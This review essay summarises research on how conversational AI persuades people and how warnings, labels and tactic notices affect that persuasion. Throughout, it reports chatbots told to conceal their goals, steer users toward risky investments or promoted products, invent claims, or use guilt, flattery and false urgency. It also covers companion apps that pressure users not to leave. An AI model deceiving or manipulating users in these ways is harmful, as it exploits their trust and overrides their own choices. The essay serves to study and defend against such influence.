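*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their experiments on 707 political issues, compared eight ways of instructing a model. The basic instructions told it only to be as persuasive as it could, while the others described a strategy. The instructions were randomly assigned for each conversation.

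The researchers measured information by having GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in every message. "Wales lowered its default urban speed limit to 20 mph in 2023" would count, because a reader could look it up, but "streets should feel safe" would not. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at .87.

The table shows how much each strategy added to the effect of the basic instructions, averaged across the experiments. The last column comes from the final experiment, which used the newest models.

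| Strategy | What the instructions told the model to do | Effect compared with basic instructions | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric drawn from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | +0.04 | 12.0 |
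| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |

Conversations under the basic instructions moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those under the information instructions moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more (r = .77), but this estimate is imprecise because there were only eight strategies (95% interval .09 to .99).

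The norms strategy, a form of social proof, is an exception to the pattern that more claims make a chatbot more persuasive. In the final experiment, it nearly tripled the number of claims, from 4.3 to 12.0, but changed political opinions by 0.9 points less than the basic instructions did. At the average rate of 0.30 points per extra claim, it should have gained more than 2 points. Perhaps people give little weight to facts about who else agrees, or dislike hearing that they are in a minority.

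Deep canvassing poses a different problem for the information account. It was the weakest strategy, but it still moved opinions by about 7 points with at most two or three checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for less than 1 point. The number of checkable claims helps explain why some conversations persuade more than others, but a chatbot that makes hardly any can still change minds, perhaps with arguments that can't be fact-checked, such as an appeal to fairness.

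The other strategies may also have failed because a chatbot carries them out badly. It has no personal experiences to share, for example. Human canvassers who listen before they argue may win trust because listening takes effort, which isn't true for a chatbot. The experiments also leave out most of the classic techniques. Nobody made a request of the participants, so the experiments couldn't test foot-in-the-door, the low-ball or door-in-the-face.

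### Contests against expert humans

Comparing AI with people shows whether human skill can make up for offering less information. Pooling earlier studies, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (g = 0.02), although results varied with the model, the subject and the way the researchers set up the conversation. Few of the human persuaders in this literature were especially skilled or had much reason to try hard.

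In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published four preregistered experiments that gave human persuaders a much better chance. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had the information instructions that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

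The human persuaders came from five groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary workers from an online research site, with no preparation.
- Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers, who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They had the topics a week ahead.
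- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
- Coached debaters were 43 of the same debaters, who came back for about eight more hours of training.

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the neutral chat, and how much further AI moved opinions.

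| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so skill clearly matters. But AI was more persuasive than every human group, and it won on all ten proposals. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

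A group average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest, 9.9, was for a coached debater. This method pulls extreme estimates towards their group's average, which could conceal an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 people were significantly more persuasive than AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

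The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

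The contest favoured AI in some ways. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. Fundraisers and debaters are also more used to speaking to people who can see them than to typing. The results show that AI is better than humans at persuading strangers in a text chat, which is the setting that matters for comparing people with chatbots, but they don't show that it would be better in person.

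### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the AI's advantage by making some of the models write at a debater's length and pace.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models obeyed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore corrected the average over time, by giving each model a new target length every day:

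today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations finished. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. The slowed models actually averaged 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

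Slowing the AI down made it 4.2 points less persuasive and removed its entire lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed in the conversation as long as they did with the full-speed version, so boredom doesn't explain the drop.

Since the instructions were the same, the AI's lead must have come from something that depends on writing a lot quickly. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human than at full speed. The constraint seems to have affected what people learned more than how they got on with the AI.

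However, the slowed AI differed from the full-speed one in message length, speed and number of claims. A very long message that arrives instantly might impress people, or leave them no time to think of objections, whatever it contains.

### What the number of claims explains

Across all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of checkable claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were (R² = 0.89). On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone, which suggests that making more claims works for people too and that AI can make more of them. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

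The R² is high but not decisive, because it comes from 13 averages. Groups that made more claims also tended to be more skilled, better prepared or faster at typing, and any of these could have contributed.

One comparison suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but did no better than the coached debaters. The gap between the slowed and full-speed AI suggests that each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points, so the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or responding more shrewdly to what the other person said.

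In the published analysis, too, AI's advantage over humans disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims. When they included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points ahead at the same number of claims, but that difference could be due to chance (−0.1 to 3.0).

Removing facts from a conversation is a more direct test than counting them, and *Just the Facts* did this in dialogues about conspiracy theories. When the AI was told to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points out of 100. When it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instructions to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard version, which did both. Because people were randomly assigned to these conditions, the results show that the content caused most of the change. They don't separate the effect of facts from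 that of arguments, though, because the first condition removed both. Facts may also matter more for conspiracy theories, which rest on claims about what happened, than for a question such as whether to raise taxes.

More claims might persuade for several reasons. Each claim could add a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items. Volume would then itself be a kind of technique, making the distinction between technique and information less clear.

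### True and false claims

In the contests, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, though accurate ones should persuade more if people learn from the facts and weigh them carefully. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75 against 0.89). The share of false claims had almost no connection with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = .05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasion depends on the number of claims, whether or not they are true.

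Asking a chatbot for more facts also tends to make its claims less accurate. In the 707-issue experiments, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under the information instructions, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of their claims inaccurate.

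False claims do not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive in themselves. The researchers told one model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instructions. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also had no extra effect across the other conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models probably make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims, and people can't easily spot them during a ten-minute chat.

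Newer models seem to make more claims even with the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 707-issue experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier work. The newer model is the most likely reason, but the two studies did not compare models under the same conditions.

### Confidence and presentation

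Another possibility is that AI persuades by sounding sure of itself. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* supports this idea with an experiment in which 888 people took a ten-question quiz for money. Most had a partner in a chat window, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% versus 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% versus 85.1%).

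Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that leave no room for doubt, than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* estimates that maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers treat the analysis as exploratory, partly because they counted words without checking how the persuaders used them.

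DeepSeek v3, a second model from the same project, used maximizers even more often than Claude but did not significantly outperform humans overall. In the June 2026 contests, AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders. It also used fewer hedges such as "maybe", but adjusting for all these markers of confidence did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may help somewhat in a quiz, where people are unsure of the answer and have little other evidence, but it doesn't explain why AI beats experts on political questions.

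In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model competed against human experts in Oxford-style debates and won 51.2% of the time. Five independent raters judged each debate without knowing who had written what. They scored the model higher for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same as the humans for evidence and originality. This is only weak evidence against the information account, because formal debates usually give both sides equal space, so a persuader who can write five times as much gains no advantage. The near-tie resembles the result for the slowed AI.

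### The donation experiment

In the last of the four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give money, not just change their opinions. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group made the same choice after a neutral chat with an AI, which is close to simply asking people to donate.

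The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the professionals raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI led by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (11.3 to 18.1) because more people gave something and those who gave were more generous. Within the session, the AI was about three times as effective as the professionals, but the sums were small and neither effect was detectable months later.

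The AI was instructed to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. Afterwards, people rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven ways of encouraging a gift. They rated the AI 10.3 points higher than the canvassers on explaining the impact of a gift, but 12.6 points higher on commitment escalation (drawing out promises step by step) and 15.0 points higher on helping them plan when and how to act.

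These ratings can't show that the AI won by securing commitments. The AI scored higher on all 14 statements, and on a separate set of questions people also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. A good general impression of the AI seems to have raised its ratings on every question.

As with the ratings in the petition experiments, the causation may also be reversed, since being convinced to give could make people feel committed. Even if the AI did ask for more commitments than the canvassers, it also wrote more, replied faster and supplied more facts.

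### The case for technique

The petition experiments are the main reason not to dismiss technique. In them, information about the issue was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, though no other strategy did much better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the choice of strategy mattered much more for changing minds than for getting signatures. The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

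The donation result also suggests that information can move people to act. The AI relied on information about what a gift would do rather than why the cause was good. People who already support the cause may still give more readily after hearing what 50 pence can buy. These two kinds of information may work in different ways.

The contests are weaker evidence about human technique than they might seem. In 71% of the human conversations in the first two experiments, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI still led by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own approach. Some may have turned to stories because they had run out of facts, or to questions because the other person was stubborn, which would make those approaches look weaker than they are.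 The researchers also didn't tell any AI persuader in the opinion contests to use anything other than information, so nobody knows how a skilled human would fare against an AI that relied on stories or promises.

A better test would vary information and technique separately. It would use four AIs, one for each combination of many or few claims, with or without requests for step-by-step commitments. All four would write messages of the same length at the same speed, and participants would then rate the cause and decide whether to sign or give. Judging by the spread of answers in the 707-issue experiments, detecting a 2-point difference in opinion between two of these groups would take about 1,000 people in each. If information changes minds and commitment produces action, the extra claims should mainly affect the ratings, while the requests for commitments should mainly affect how many people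 sign or give.

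## What happens when people notice the attempt

Many compliance techniques work best on people who take each request at face value. Someone who realises that the first request was meant to prepare them for the second has a reason to refuse. Whether noticing protects people may depend on what they know: that their partner is an AI, that it wants something from them, or that it is using a particular technique.

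### Persuasion knowledge and reactance

In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn about others' attempts to influence them. A shopper who has heard "this offer ends tonight" many times recognises it as a sales tactic and gives it less weight. Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to resist pressure. People who think someone is restricting their freedom to choose try to reassert it by arguing, walking away or doing the opposite. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) uses both ideas to explain why users might turn against a chatbot.

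People who merely discount a message should move less towards the persuader's view, while those who react against it should get angry and may end up further from that view than they started.

Noticing the attempt should most weaken techniques that depend on a false impression, such as a fake concession in door-in-the-face or a pretended discovery in the low-ball. It should also weaken foot-in-the-door if people attribute their first yes to a sales trick. An if-then plan should still work, because a person who wants to vote has no reason to mind knowing why the chatbot asked what time they will go.

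### Knowing that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

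The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval for the difference −2.9 to 0.8). Only older people responded noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one.

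The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two earlier studies in which people rated messages lower when the label named an AI as the author. In one, they judged arguments less persuasive, and in the other, they liked vaccine messages less. But people may think less of an AI's argument and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

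Labels don't make chatbots less persuasive in conversation either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. The label probably failed because it added no information, as at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this.

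### Knowing that it wants something

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position to argue for and orders to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups' did. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift.

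People who read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and mentally argued back more than those who saw only the AI label. Their anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This looks more like discounting than reactance, but the researchers measured these responses after the change in opinion, so the measurements can't establish what caused that change.

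A general warning seems to work about as well as one that also says which side the chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people before a political conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, attitudes shifted 3.2 points less than in the unwarned group after the general warning, and 3.5 points less when people also learned which side the chatbot would take.

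The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, but Orchinik and Rand leave open whether a warning would also make an AI less persuasive when it tries to correct a false belief. An ideal warning would help people tell good arguments from bad ones rather than make them harder to persuade in general.

Some of the reduction may come from underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot may try to manipulate them might not like to admit that it succeeded. Outcomes that require people to give something up would help to rule this out. The first experiment did include a choice between two charities, but the main result is an average of that choice and four attitude questions.

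Roughly half of the persuasive effect remained in both projects. That is reasonable if much of it came from information, because a fact is still true even if the person stating it has a motive. A juror knows that a defence lawyer is paid to argue for one side and may still find the alibi convincing. Warnings can also fail completely, as they did in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments on biased autocomplete, where people were writing the arguments themselves.

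### A bookshop with hidden promotions

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people resist when a chatbot tries to sell them something. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as promoted, so someone who ignored promotion would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time.

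The researchers ran two preregistered studies. In January 2026 they compared a search page with two chatbots, one that only listed the promoted books first and one told to persuade people to choose them. In February they added two more versions of the persuasive chatbot. One came with a warning that it would promote certain products and a "Sponsored" label beside each one. The other was told to hide its intent. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar for all five.

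| What people used | People | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

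The last column shows what share of the books that people named as promoted really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

In the two baseline groups, which promoted books through placement alone, moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a promoted book by 34 percentage points, compared with using a chatbot that only listed those books first.

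The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book by 5.7 points, to 55.5%, but this drop could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. If the warning had halved the effect of persuasion, as warnings did for political opinions, the share would have been about 44%, clearly lower than the one observed. The comparison is between two studies run a few weeks apart, so random assignment doesn't fully rule out other differences between the groups, but recruitment and procedure were much the same.

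Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was saying. A label shows that a book is promoted, but not that the chatbot praised it for a paragraph and dismissed its rivals in a few words. Another possible reason is that sponsorship is weak evidence that a novel is bad. Someone who learns that a chatbot is paid to oppose a tax can suspect that it left out the arguments in favour, whereas a promoted thriller may be as enjoyable as any other.

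The stakes were also low, so people may not have cared enough to resist the chatbot. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead, and only 30% to 39% kept it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the groups, so the chatbot had not pushed people into choices they valued less.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been promoted and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, but by only 1 point among those who had used the search page. The drop was as large in the group that had seen the labels all along, so people apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

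### Why hiding the attempt weakened it

Fewer people chose a promoted book when the chatbot hid its intent to persuade (40.7%) than when it persuaded openly (61.2%), although hiding should help if noticing makes people resist. One reason it didn't help is that only 22% of people who met the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, so resistance from people who noticed could have had only a limited effect. Hiding the intent reduced that figure to 15%.

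The chatbots hid their intent by using the same persuasive tactics less. The openly persuasive versions tied promoted books to the reader's own tastes far more often than other books, a gap of 65 percentage points that fell to 33 when the chatbots hid their intent. The open versions also gave rival books a flat, minimal description much more often than promoted ones (a gap of 42 points), while the versions that hid their intent did so only slightly more often (8 points). Descriptions of promoted books were 67 words longer than the others in the open versions, but only 29 words longer when the intent was hidden.

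These strategies statistically accounted for 57% of the drop in persuasion, and adding measures of wording and length raised this to over 90%. The models adapted their strategies to each customer, so this analysis can't prove that the strategies caused the customers' choices. For example, a customer who describes their tastes in detail makes it easier to write a personal recommendation, and may also be easier to please. Still, the simplest explanation is that the chatbot's most effective methods were also conspicuous, and it gave up some of them to avoid being noticed.

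The labelled version is therefore the better test of how knowing about a persuasion attempt affects customers. The labels changed only what customers knew, and the chatbot behaved almost exactly as it had without them. In the hidden version, the persuasion was different.

Even when it hid its attempt to persuade, the chatbot got 14 points more than the one that only listed promoted books first, and very few people could say which books it had favoured.

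### Knowing the technique

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, told people how a chatbot was manipulating them while it was happening. They had 488 Americans ask the chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person towards risky investments, and could use at most one of 17 manipulative tactics in each reply, including flattery and appeals to authority.

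After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply they received that used a tactic, and clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden motive it might serve. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't get the warning and tags.

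That is a larger reduction than the general warnings produced, but it doesn't show that naming the technique helped. The notices also revealed the chatbot's motive, and they appeared throughout the conversation. Comparing them with notices that revealed only the motive would show how much naming the tactics added. The chatbots also differed, and exposure probably reduces the influence of one that uses flattery to push a harmful idea more than one that supplies facts about a policy.

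People rarely used what they had learned to confront the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the group with notices. People questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of the messages, disputed what it said in 28.4%, and showed no resistance in 40.5%. People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its view (r = .28), though they may have agreed with it more to begin with.

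These notices were accurate because the chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use. Outside an experiment, software would have to recognise tactics from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, their labels agreed only moderately with each other and hardly at all with an AI classifier's.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching people the techniques in advance helps. A chatbot helped 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten points it used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring one brand, and people then chose whether to follow its suggestion. Some had first read a briefing on five such tactics, and some of those also had to write an example. Others got no briefing, but when a classifier detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and asked them to think again. Some of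 them could dismiss the dog's question, while the rest had to type an answer.

| Protection | Followed the chatbot's suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment, can be dismissed | 53.7% |
| Warning at the moment, requires an answer | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In a choice between two hotels, the chatbot favoured the more expensive one, which had lower ratings. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of people who got this warning.

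Both briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points. The effects narrowly missed significance, but each group had only 30 people, so the result doesn't show that briefings fail. The briefings also did not differ significantly from the best warning, and a larger study might well find that they protect people almost as well.

Participants in the experiment could also flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. The successful warning helped people resist manipulation, but it did not make them flag more messages. It may have worked by making people pause before choosing, rather than by teaching them to recognise manipulation. If so, it might also make them reject good suggestions. Every group got the manipulative versions of the ten suggestions, so there was no control group to show how many people would have accepted the same suggestions made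 plainly.

### Chatbots told to manipulate

Techniques that people easily recognise should add little to a chatbot's influence, or even reduce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people discuss a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a hidden goal. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

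In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% without that instruction. Both versions shifted opinions on policy and won more petition signatures than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. Its advantage was clearer in the health task, where it changed more people's preference between two supplements.

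Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while speaking ill of an outside group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. People may easily recognise appeals to fear and guilt as pressure, which would fit both persuasion knowledge and reactance. But the model may also have used these appeals when a person was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct the correlations for the number of tests.

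### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can apply pressure that is hard to miss. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, ending each conversation with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this.

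In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

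| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Wish to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

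All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The relative effects are very large, but even the most successful reply gained less than a minute and a half. The manipulative replies also invite a response, whereas an ordinary farewell closes the conversation, so a plain request to stay, such as "Would you like to keep talking?", would have been a fairer control.

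Curiosity explained part of the effect of hinting at one more thing, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Reactance in a chat would look like this, with people writing back to object. One person told the companion that its reply was "a little creepy", which an operator counting messages would record as engagement.

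Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some offered to return later. Being polite to the chatbot kept them there a little longer, as expected under the "computers are social actors" account.

Participants' wish to leave the app rose sharply when the chatbot grabbed them or pleaded, and less when it demanded an answer. It did not rise when the chatbot hinted at one more thing, even though participants rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Evidently, people can recognise a tactic without turning against it. The reply that held people longest was also among the least resented. Participants met it only once, though, and someone who heard it every night might come to resent it.
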